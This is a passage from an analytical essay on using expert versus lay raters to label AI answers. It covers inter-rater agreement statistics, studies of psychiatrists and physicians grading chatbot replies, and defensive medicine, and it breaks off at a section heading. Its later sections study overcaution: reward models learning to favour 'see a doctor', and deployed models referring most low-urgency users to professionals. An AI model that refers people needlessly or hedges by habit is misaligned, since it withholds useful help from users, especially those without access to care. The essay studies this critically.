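Defenders of expert labels can fairly reply to Meehl and Tetlock that a rater usually doesn't have to predict anything. Suppose a woman with cancer asks a chatbot how long people in her situation tend to live. Her oncologist may be poor at predicting how long this particular patient will live, but can still see that one answer uses survival figures from before the current treatment or for a different stage of the disease. Spotting such errors takes knowledge, and specialists did much better than outsiders on the knowledge questions in the GPQA exam.

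The reply works less well when the answers differ mainly in their predictions about how people will behave. Suppose a man asks whether to confront his sister about their mother's will, and one answer recommends a phone call while the other recommends a lawyer's letter. No reference book can show which is better. A rater who picks the phone call is predicting how the sister will react. A family therapist may have seen many such quarrels, but probably only through the people who sought her help.

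Lay raters have the same problem and know less. Meehl and Grove compared professionals with formulas, not with laypeople, and Tetlock's specialists were as accurate as the newspaper readers. These findings are a reason to doubt that a credential alone justifies paying several times as much for a label, but not a reason to expect lay raters to be more accurate.

Experts could do worse than laypeople where feedback misleads a whole profession, as it misled the typhoid doctor. Medicine has also had to abandon some practices that most doctors believed in. Experts misled in this way would all make the same mistakes, like the paediatricians who learned dosing from one textbook. On comfort and clarity, a lay rater may even have better feedback than a professional, as a widow does when she knows which of her friends' letters helped her.

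These arguments are plausible, but the evidence on prediction doesn't test them. Researchers could test them with old medical records by showing doctors and lay raters two prognoses for the same patient, one much closer to what happened, and asking which is more accurate.

### A checklist for extra weight

A developer can ask the following questions separately for each kind of judgment, since the same doctor may judge doses well but long-term prognosis poorly.

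- **Is this the right thing to measure?** If the aim is less pain or a parent who knows what to do, a professional grade of something else may be a poor substitute, however carefully the expert gives it.
- **Can the rater check the answer?** If she can look up the dose or trace the error in the code, her label deserves extra weight even if she has had little feedback on the job.
- **If not, are there reliable signs to go by?** An infection in a newborn produces early signs. The fall of a government five years from now may not.
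- **Does she find out when she is wrong?** The feedback should come soon, and it should not depend on her own actions or on which clients happen to return.
- **Has she done this particular task many times?** A title or a degree doesn't show that.
- **Has anyone compared people like her with lay raters or a simple rule?** A good record on a similar task counts for more than any of the indirect signs above, and for much more than how confident she feels.

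## What does it mean when experts disagree with each other?

Without an answer key, researchers often check whether experts agree with one another. Experts may disagree because each consistently applies a different standard, in which case a laboratory can identify the standards and choose between them. They may also disagree because an expert is strict about one answer and lenient about the next for no visible reason, which leaves the laboratory no standard to choose. Of two studies from 2026, the first points mainly to different standards and the second mainly to variation from case to case.

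### Three ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it overstates how well raters agree when both approve nearly everything, because many of their verdicts would match by chance. Suppose two paediatricians each judge whether the same 100 answers are safe. Each approves 80, and they give the same verdict on 84. If each had chosen 80 answers to approve at random, they would have agreed on about 68 (64 that both approve and 4 that both reject).

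Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement researchers observe, and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect if verdicts were paired at random. Here Dₒ is 0.16 and Dₑ is 0.32, so alpha is 0.5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule, data with an alpha below 0.667 are too unreliable to draw conclusions from. On a five-point scale, researchers can also count a two-point gap as worse than a one-point gap.

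Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. If the two paediatricians each rejected 20 answers but never the same ones, they would disagree on 40, and alpha would be 1 − 0.40/0.32, or −0.25. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) attributes negative values to systematic disagreement or sampling error.

Raters can disagree systematically without holding opposite opinions. Suppose one doctor gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. The formula for alpha pools their scores, and two scores drawn at random from that pool would differ half the time. The doctors' scores for the same answer always differ, so alpha is 1 − 1/0.5, or −1, even though neither doctor thinks any answer is better than another.

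The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V stands for variance. V(raters) is large if some raters are stricter than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, including carelessness. If answers contribute 3 parts of the variance, strictness 2 and the rest 5, the ICC is 0.3. Psychologists often call anything below 0.40 poor. If the answers are all about equally good, even small disagreements will lower the ICC.

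### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered 90 messages each. After a 90-minute session practising with the scoring guide, three certified psychiatrists each scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

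| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, Rater A | Mean, Rater B | Mean, Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
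| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every intraclass correlation (ICC) is poor. The ICC for all factors pooled is 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the pooled ICC to 0.525, which is still only fair.

The psychiatrists disagreed about every subject, but somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. They differed most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where scores were on average 0.60 points away from the group's mean. The average was 0.57 for answers about self-harm, 0.56 for delusions, and lowest for ADHD, at 0.46. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

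After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist and described three outlooks. Rater A put safety first and asked about each answer, "could this hurt someone?" This rater generally passed answers that did no harm, even if they offered little therapeutic help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another.

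### Must an answer state that it comes from an AI?

The raters disagreed most about boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Rater A spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Rater A scored 4.

In the interviews, Rater C reported giving a high grade only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. An AI can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult, so Rater C considered the reminder essential. Rater A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. (Whether such disclaimers make models too cautious is a separate question.)

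This is like the case of the two doctors who give constant scores of 4 and 2, and it explains why alpha is clearly negative for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. That is true of the level of the scores, but the psychiatrists didn't rank the answers in opposite orders. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so they tended, very weakly, to favour the same answers. For the other three factors with a negative alpha, the margins of error include zero.

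The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a psychiatrist who marks every answer down by two points still gives the same preference labels. Rater C's standard would affect a comparison only when one answer included the reminder and the other didn't. Rater C would then choose the answer with the reminder, and Rater A might not.

### Is the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different principles, and that more training or discussion would not resolve it. The evidence for this is strong for boundaries, where Rater C gave 92% of answers the same score and could explain the rule behind it, which makes carelessness an implausible explanation.

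Even here, the scoring guide may have contributed to the disagreement. It describes a 2 as "no disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role plus a referral when needed. An answer that refers the user to a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits the first half of the 2 and the second half of the 4. Splitting the factor into two questions would have removed this ambiguity, but someone would still have had to decide whether an AI needs to remind users that it is an AI, and that is a real disagreement about what an AI should do.

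The case is weaker for the other factors. The study had one psychiatrist per outlook, so it can't separate a professional philosophy from one person's habits. Nobody scored the same answer twice, so the study can't measure how much of the disagreement was noise. The researchers also used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found in the scores, and a thoughtful professional can usually give a coherent reason after the fact.

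One of these explanations seems to conflict with the scoring guide. The paper takes Rater C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm to mean that Rater C saw more danger in the answers, which would fit a consistently strict outlook. But in the guide, a 5 on severity means "no foreseeable harm". If Rater C followed it, Rater C found the answers safer than either colleague did, but scored them much lower on empathy and boundaries. It is also odd that Rater A, who put safety first, scored the answers lower on safety than Rater C did.

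The psychiatrists may not have made eight separate judgments either. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were very strongly correlated (0.91). Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries were too (0.90), while Rater C's were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

Other panels have agreed much more closely on the same subjects. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three per conversation. The clinicians trained beforehand, used a form with 30 specific items and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their alpha was 0.77. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

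The form also set some ratings in advance. It assigned a middling rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", to a chatbot that failed to disclose that it was an AI, so Rater A and Rater C would have had much less to disagree about. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that built the test, and may already have had similar views.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two raters reached similar agreement on psychosis, the subject that most divided the psychiatrists. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. Their kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.80. The researchers had first rewritten the questions on which raters disagreed, and the paper doesn't describe the two raters as clinicians.

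Jafari and colleagues reasonably reply that long training may teach experts to conform without resolving their disagreements. They describe their result as an "existence proof" that experts can disagree this much in a carefully run study, and call for replication. Three people and one training session can't support a much stronger claim. A better test would be to recruit several psychiatrists of each outlook, have them declare it before scoring, and see whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other.

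### Yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for testing models, offers a much larger sample. Physicians judged whether a model's answer met a specific criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it.

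The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they said yes 77% of the time, they would disagree on about 35% by chance alone, which puts alpha a little under 0.4. That is higher than the psychiatrists' pooled alpha of 0.147, though the scales are too different for a close comparison.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in verdicts comes from. Differences in how strict physicians are overall explain 2.4% of it, and differences in how easy the criteria are to meet explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is unexplained. They call the 2.4% an intraclass correlation too, but here a low figure is good, because it means the physicians were about equally strict.

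The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers that both physicians noticed, because the analysis doesn't include a term for the case itself. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a pair of physicians is half their rate of disagreement, or about 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, about 60% of the variation is disagreement of some kind, and a little over 20 of the 81.8 percentage points are differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

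Borgohain and Mariathas found very little that predicted which cases would divide the physicians. Missing information was one of the few factors that did. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
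| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This makes sense if physicians fill in the gaps differently. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one doctor may picture a six-week-old, for whom a fever is an emergency, and another a five-year-old. Rater B described the same problem to Jafari and colleagues: "I might imagine a different person than you do." When the medical evidence is unsettled, two doctors can easily agree that a good answer should say so.

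These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of that may be because physicians judged answers to incomplete questions against criteria that are harder to apply.

Physicians disagreed no less when they graded answers in their own specialty, but this test was weak. The researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions they graded most often, and on average only 42% of a physician's questions fell into that specialty. A better test might find that specialists agree more with other graders, but that wouldn't show that they are right more often.

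### Why the two studies point to different causes

The different scales probably explain part of the contrast. A psychiatrist who is one point stricter than a colleague can give a lower score to almost every answer on a five-point scale. With yes-or-no criteria, the same strictness changes the verdict only on answers that barely pass. Since most HealthBench answers passed, two physicians could have quite different standards and still pass most of the same answers.

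The criteria also differ in breadth. To rate "Boundaries", a psychiatrist has to decide what an AI ought to disclose, whereas a narrow criterion leaves few such decisions to the rater. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the test that Bentley and colleagues studied, credits narrower questions with helping clinicians and LLM judges agree.

The number of raters matters too. Rater C supplied a third of the psychiatrists' scores, so one unusual standard had a large effect. One such person among 186 physicians would have little effect. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

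The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The 2.4% covers only differences in how strict physicians are overall, whereas Rater C was strict about some things and lenient about others. Borgohain and Mariathas briefly report an analysis that adds a term for how each physician reads each criterion, and about half of the 15.8% attributed to criteria moved to that term. So perhaps 8% of the variation comes from physicians who consistently interpret particular criteria differently. That is much closer to what happened with boundaries, though still far less than the unexplained variation.

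Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians judging the same answer differently at different times. Neither study can measure this, because nobody judged the same answer twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies on two occasions. When a pathologist first diagnosed atypia, a borderline abnormality, the second diagnosis matched only 53% of the time.

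### Experts who change their minds

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score the same material again after about three months. Nine specialists in language technology and IT had first rated business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. Only 37.5% of the repeated scores were the same, while 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. The results show that experts' scores can drift, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

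The researchers also tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, imitate each expert's scores. They first gave it information about the expert's background, then added the expert's own account of how he or she scores. The added account made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, as the neonatal nurses did at first. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. The same doubt applies to the psychiatrists' interviews. But an 8-billion-parameter model may simply be bad at following a description of someone's standards, so the result is weaker evidence about experts than it seems.

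The model imitated scores for technical validity, market size and specificity much better (33% to 36% exact matches) than scores for innovativeness, customer need and competitive advantage (4% to 10%). Lin and colleagues explain that the first three can be judged from the proposal itself, while the others require outside knowledge or value judgments. This is plausible for specificity but less convincing for market size, which the paper elsewhere says requires outside knowledge.

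### What disagreement implies for accuracy

When two experts give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong. If pairs of experts disagree on a share d of such questions, their average accuracy can't exceed 1 − d/2. Pairs of physicians who judged the same HealthBench case disagreed about 22% of the time, so if every case has one right answer, at most about 89% of their verdicts are correct.

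If the physicians were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 87% of the time. The true figure could be much lower if they share mistakes, as the paediatricians with the same textbook did.

For a question like Rater C's, the limit doesn't apply until somebody decides whether an answer must mention that it comes from an AI. Averaging doesn't make that decision well. If Rater A gives a 4 and Rater C a 2, the average is 3, which the scoring guide reserves for answers with a partial disclaimer that are slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought the answer was like that. (Some training methods keep both scores instead.)

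High agreement wouldn't prove the labels right either, because the people who write the criteria can disagree. In the guide that Jafari and colleagues used, an answer earns top marks for actionability if it gives the user a tailored, step-by-step plan. Reese and colleagues count any actionable advice to a user with psychosis as a fault, since nobody has shown that language models can give such advice safely. If two panels each used one of these sets of criteria, the raters could all agree that an answer contains a plan, but one panel would reward the model for it and the other would penalise it.

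## Do professional raters teach models to be too cautious?

Experts may agree with one another just because they share a habit of caution. If every paediatrician on a panel prefers the answer recommending hospital for a feverish child, they may be right about the medicine, but they may also have learned to avoid blame for the rare child who turns out to be seriously ill.

Professionals practise defensively when they act to lower their own risk of blame or a lawsuit rather than to serve the client. A doctor might order a scan mainly so that nobody can accuse her of missing something, or turn away a complicated patient for fear of being blamed. If doctors and lawyers bring this habit to labelling, models could learn to send people to professionals they don't need or can't reach.

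### How common is defensive practice?

David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania physicians in six specialties at high risk of lawsuits, including emergency medicine, obstetrics and neurosurgery, and 93% reported practising defensive medicine. The survey took place during a volatile period for malpractice insurance, according to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, so the figure may be higher than in calmer years.

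*The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians* (Kakemam, Arab-Zozani and colleagues, 2022) reviews this survey and 26 others, covering 14,603 physicians in all. The share who reported defensive practice ranged from 6.7% to 99.8%. The lowest figure comes from a survey of 45 Dutch neurosurgeons that also produced a figure of 64.4%, so much of the variation is probably due to differences in what the researchers asked.

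The share of physicians who report defensive referrals also depends on how a survey counts them. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* surveyed 340 Egyptian physicians, and 82.9% reported arranging unnecessary referrals. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* surveyed 211 physicians, and 44% reported defensive referrals at least "sometimes". Adding those who answered "rarely" raises the Jordanian figure to 78%, close to the Egyptian one, which apparently includes anyone who had ever made such a referral.

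These surveys show that most doctors have practised defensively at some time, but not how often defensiveness changes their decisions. *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, presented physicians with nine hypothetical cases in which a patient probably had a minor problem but might have a serious one. It asked what they would do and why, without revealing the survey's purpose, and listed fear of malpractice claims as one of five possible reasons.

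For the typical test or procedure, about 8% of the physicians who chose it gave malpractice as their main reason. But almost half of the physicians would have ordered a CT scan for a 15-year-old who had hit his head in a skateboard accident, and 45% of that group gave malpractice as their main reason. Since the researchers had chosen cases in which they expected fear of lawsuits to matter, they concluded that it was the main conscious reason for less than 8% of diagnostic procedures overall.

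Self-reports can mislead in either direction. A doctor who wants malpractice law changed has a reason to exaggerate, while one who treats the survey as a test of medical knowledge will give a clinical reason for everything. Some doctors may not know their own motives. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a practice can become so customary that physicians forget it began as protection against lawsuits. This possibility matters most for preference labels, because a physician who labels answers anonymously is unlikely to be sued over them, so any defensiveness in her labels would probably come from habit.

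Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used patient records, rather than asking doctors, to study the effect of malpractice liability. In the US Military Health System, active-duty patients treated on a military base can't sue for malpractice, but their dependents can, and so can anyone the system sends to a civilian hospital. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how the two economists compared these groups in the records of nearly 12 million people. They also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients into civilian care, where they could sue.

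Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse outcomes. In the published paper, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber call their evidence for the 5% figure "suggestive". The effect may also differ outside the military, where fewer doctors are on a salary and patients are usually less healthy than active-duty personnel. Still, this is better evidence than any survey offers that fear of lawsuits changes what doctors do. The effect was largest in diagnosis, which is also the stage a person is at when they ask a chatbot about a new symptom.

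### How blame lowers the threshold for referral

Suppose a person has a probability p of being seriously ill. If we send them to a doctor and they are well, the needless visit costs C(over). If we keep them at home and they are ill, the mistake costs C(miss). The expected cost of referring them is therefore (1 − p) × C(over), and the expected cost of keeping them at home is p × C(miss). Referral is the better choice when

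p > C(over) / (C(over) + C(miss))

If a needless visit does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 19, the threshold for advising a visit is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of illness. A doctor who misses an illness may also face a complaint, a lawsuit and a damaged reputation. If she counts these as 80 more units of harm, her threshold falls to 1/100, or 1%.

If 100 feverish children each have a 3% chance of serious illness, sending them all to hospital means 97 needless visits, and keeping them all at home means three missed illnesses. If a needless visit does a family 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 19, the totals are 97 and 57, so a doctor who counts only harm to the families keeps the children at home. A doctor who also fears blame counts each missed illness as 99, for a total of 297, and sends all 100 children to hospital. The extra 240 units of harm would fall on the doctor, so the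 parents have no reason to want them reflected in her label.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated a 6.7-to-1 weighting for radiologists, which gives a threshold of about 13% by the same formula. Their estimate does not separate the part of the weighting that reflects harm to patients from the part that reflects fear of blame.

### How a reward model spreads the habit

If a feverish child has a 3% chance of serious illness, a rater who would go to the emergency room only at a risk of 5% or more picks the answer that says to watch the child at home, while a rater who would go at 1% picks the one that says to go. A similarly cautious lawyer might prefer an answer that says to hire a lawyer over one that explains how to reply to a landlord's notice. Cautious raters may also reward hedging, or a disclaimer that the AI is not a doctor.

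The reward model learns from many such choices that a phrase like "see a doctor" tends to raise an answer's score. Suppose raters prefer the answer with that phrase 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the phrase then adds about 1.4 points. Now a user writes that the nearest clinic is a day's drive away and asks what to do in the meantime. An answer that explains how to care for the child at home scores 1 point, while an answer that only says to see a doctor scores 1.4 and is ranked higher.

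For this family, the harm of a needless visit might be 5 instead of 1, which would raise the right threshold from 5% to about 21%. If they can't reach a doctor at all, only telling them to see one is useless however ill the child is. A reward model could learn to make an exception for such users, but only if the training data included enough of them and the raters had taken their circumstances into account.

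Training can also exaggerate the raters' preferences. If 80% of labels favour referral, a model that copied the raters would refer people 80% of the time. But reinforcement learning rewards whichever answer scores higher, so the model may refer nearly everyone unless the developer limits how far training can change it.

### Blame, self-interest and sound care can produce the same label

A rater may prefer the answer that recommends a referral for reasons other than fear of blame. The table shows four raters considering the same child, who has a 3% chance of serious illness if the parent's description is complete.

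| Rater | Cost of a needless visit | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Rater's estimate of the chance | Preferred advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the family's costs | 1 | 19 | 5% | 3% | Stay home |
| Also fears blame | 1 | 99 | 1% | 3% | See a doctor |
| Has an interest in more visits | 0.2 | 19 | 1% | 3% | See a doctor |
| Allows for what the parent may have left out | 1 | 19 | 5% | 6% | See a doctor |

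The third rater earns her living from appointments, so she sees little harm in an unnecessary one. The fourth is being careful. In her clinic she could examine the child and ask questions, but as a rater she has only a few lines of text, and the parent may not have mentioned a stiff neck. Given what she knows, she is right to prefer referral.

A fifth rater might put the harm of a miss at 99 purely out of concern for the child. That is a difference in weighting, and many parents would agree with her. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly notes that defensive medicine isn't always bad for patients. Much of it consists of tests for unlikely but severe conditions, and such a test occasionally saves a life.

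Finally, the caution may come from the developer. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer answers that recommend a professional, the labels will reflect the developer's fear of lawsuits, whoever the raters are.

### What professionals say they want from AI

In Szymanski and colleagues' study, dietitians and psychologists favoured answers that referred people to their own profession. The LLM judge often chose such answers too, so the preference isn't unique to professionals.

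Lawyers have described their views in more detail. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held small workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, mostly American attorneys, law teachers and students. The experts read realistic questions from laypeople about matters such as evictions, divorces and arrests. For a few of the questions, each expert chose among seven kinds of reply, from a content warning or a refusal to a recommended course of action.

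Most of the lawyers preferred a reply that gave relevant information without a definite judgment. Many also wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer would at a first meeting. Few voted for recommending an action, and none voted for a content warning. Lawyers don't seem to want AI to answer every legal question by telling the user to ask a lawyer.

But the experts distinguished firmly between legal information and legal opinion. Several thought a chatbot could state that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but shouldn't tell someone that falling asleep in a parked car after drinking might count as drunk driving. A person who asks about having done this probably wants to know whether it counts.

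The experts gave several good reasons for caution. Users leave out important facts, and chatbots have invented court cases. Conversations with a chatbot also lack the legal protection of conversations with an attorney, so a prosecutor could obtain a user's confession. Other reasons had more to do with the rules that lawyers work under. One participant noted that lawyers can be liable for negligence even for informal suggestions. Another argued that uncontrolled AI advice amounts to practising law without a licence, which American states prohibit.

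Licensing rules protect clients from bad advice and lawyers from competition. A lawyer who applies these rules to a chatbot could be acting out of concern for the user, self-interest or professional habit, and the workshops weren't designed to distinguish these motives. Two participants did stress that advice is of little use if it assumes resources the user doesn't have, such as access to a public defender.

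Participants who used AI more often were more open to detailed, tailored replies. Experience with AI may have made them less cautious, or less cautious lawyers may be more likely to use it. Either way, a laboratory that recruits lawyers who already like AI may get less cautious labels than the profession as a whole would give. The study involved 20 people discussing policy for the chatbots of 2023, so it is better evidence of what lawyers worry about than of how they would label today's answers.

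Professionals also disagree about how cautious an AI should be. The psychiatrists, for example, disagreed about whether an answer must say that it comes from an AI. In the same paper, Jafari and colleagues warn that a generic disclaimer followed by a refusal can feel invalidating to a user and may leave someone in a crisis with nowhere to turn.

### Fewer disclaimers, but many referrals

Medical disclaimers have become less common in models' answers, though we might expect the reverse if expert labels were making models ever more cautious. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each, and looked for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022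 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

The decline is less conclusive than it sounds, partly because the study had only one model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for the four models from 2025 average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave many disclaimers. Other researchers have found disclaimers far more often. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o added one to 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, newer models included disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain, but in only 28% of answers about images. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the question and on what researchers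 count as a disclaimer.

More importantly, Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. A model could therefore stop saying that it isn't a doctor but still advise every user to see one.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) observed roughly this in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they put 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough at first, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse.

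The published counts give a rough estimate of over-referral. GPT-4o, Claude and Grok each told the user outright to see a professional in answer to at least 51 of the 77 low-urgency questions, or about two-thirds. The minimum for DeepSeek is 20, because it more often advised seeing a doctor only if things got worse. At least 47 of Claude's 87 urgent referrals were for questions that the human raters had not placed in the high-urgency group.

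But the same models could also be too relaxed. GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them for low-urgency questions. So at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions got no urgent referral from GPT-4o, though it told nearly all of those users to see a professional. (Some of them may not have needed to rush, since the high-urgency group included people who needed a "timely" visit as well as emergencies.)

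A lower threshold for referral can't explain why a model both sends people with minor complaints to a doctor and fails to tell some of the sickest to hurry. A doctor who refers people at a 1% risk of serious illness instead of 5% sends too many of them to hospital but misses fewer serious illnesses. A model that makes both mistakes has trouble distinguishing minor complaints from urgent ones, although all four models did refer people more urgently as the questions became more urgent. Better expert labels might help models make that distinction. The estimates are approximate because GPT-4o classified the answers, and it agreed only moderately with doctors on some models' answers.

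In emergencies, a disclaimer may not indicate which answers are dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* covers ten invented eye emergencies, and the share of potentially harmful answers varied widely from one emergency to another. DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost unrelated to how often its answers were harmful.

None of these studies traces the models' behaviour to particular raters. Reis and colleagues suggest the many disclaimers and referrals show that developers know about the risk of liability. If so, the companies may have asked for this caution themselves.

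### How to isolate the fear of liability

None of the labelling studies discussed here separates fear of liability from other motives for caution. Frakes and Gruber were able to do this for medical treatment because the law barred some patients from suing. Researchers could do something similar for labels with a randomised experiment.

Researchers would start with old medical records with known outcomes and turn each into a question with two answers that differ only in whether they refer the person to a doctor. The chance of serious illness would range from well under 1% to about 20% across the cases. Physicians would estimate that chance for each case and then choose the better answer. This would show how high each physician thinks the risk must be to justify a referral, separately from how well she recognises illness.

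The researchers would randomly assign the physicians to three groups. The first would label anonymously, with a written guarantee that nobody could hold them responsible. The second would know that users would see their names and licence numbers beside their chosen answers. The third would work under a laboratory's usual terms. If the second group had a lower threshold than the first, fear of blame would be the likely reason. Comparing the third group with the other two would then show how much that fear affects ordinary labelling.

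Researchers would need separate comparisons to test the other motives. They could test for self-interest by varying whether an answer refers the person to the rater's own profession or to another. They could test for sound care by giving some raters a full medical history and others only the user's message. If the raters with the history refer less often, at least part of the other raters' caution was a response to missing information.

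The experiment would need about 390 labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share who prefer referral, and more in practice because labels from the same physician tend to be similar. It would also miss caution that has become a habit, since a written guarantee won't undo a physician's training and twenty years of ordering precautionary scans. Comparing physicians from places with strict and lenient malpractice laws might detect some of this habitual caution, although they would differ in other ways too.

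### How strong is the case?

Professional raters may plausibly teach models to refer people to professionals too often, but the case that they teach models to add too many disclaimers is weak. Fear of lawsuits changes how doctors practise, and several popular models in 2025 referred people to professionals more often than necessary. But nobody has shown that doctors' labels caused this, or that lay raters would have chosen differently. A parent with no medical training may well prefer "go to the emergency room" because it feels safer.

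A developer can reduce the problem without knowing the raters' motives. It can ask physicians how likely a serious illness is, which is the part they know most about, separately from which answer they prefer. The developer can then decide openly how much weight to give a needless visit and a missed illness, and choose different weights for a family that lives a day's drive from the nearest clinic.

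## Can expert labels lock in beliefs that later prove wrong?

A developer can ask physicians for the facts and decide how to weigh them, but this works only if the physicians have the facts right. Sometimes a whole profession believes something false, and its members then agree on the wrong label, like the paediatricians who all learned dosing from one textbook.

Medicine has good records of such mistakes. In a medical reversal, a better study, usually a randomised trial, finds that an established practice works no better than doing less, or does harm. National stroke guidelines, for example, recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, published in 2009, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. The patients with stockings also had more adverse events (5% vs. 1%).

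### How often does medicine reverse itself?

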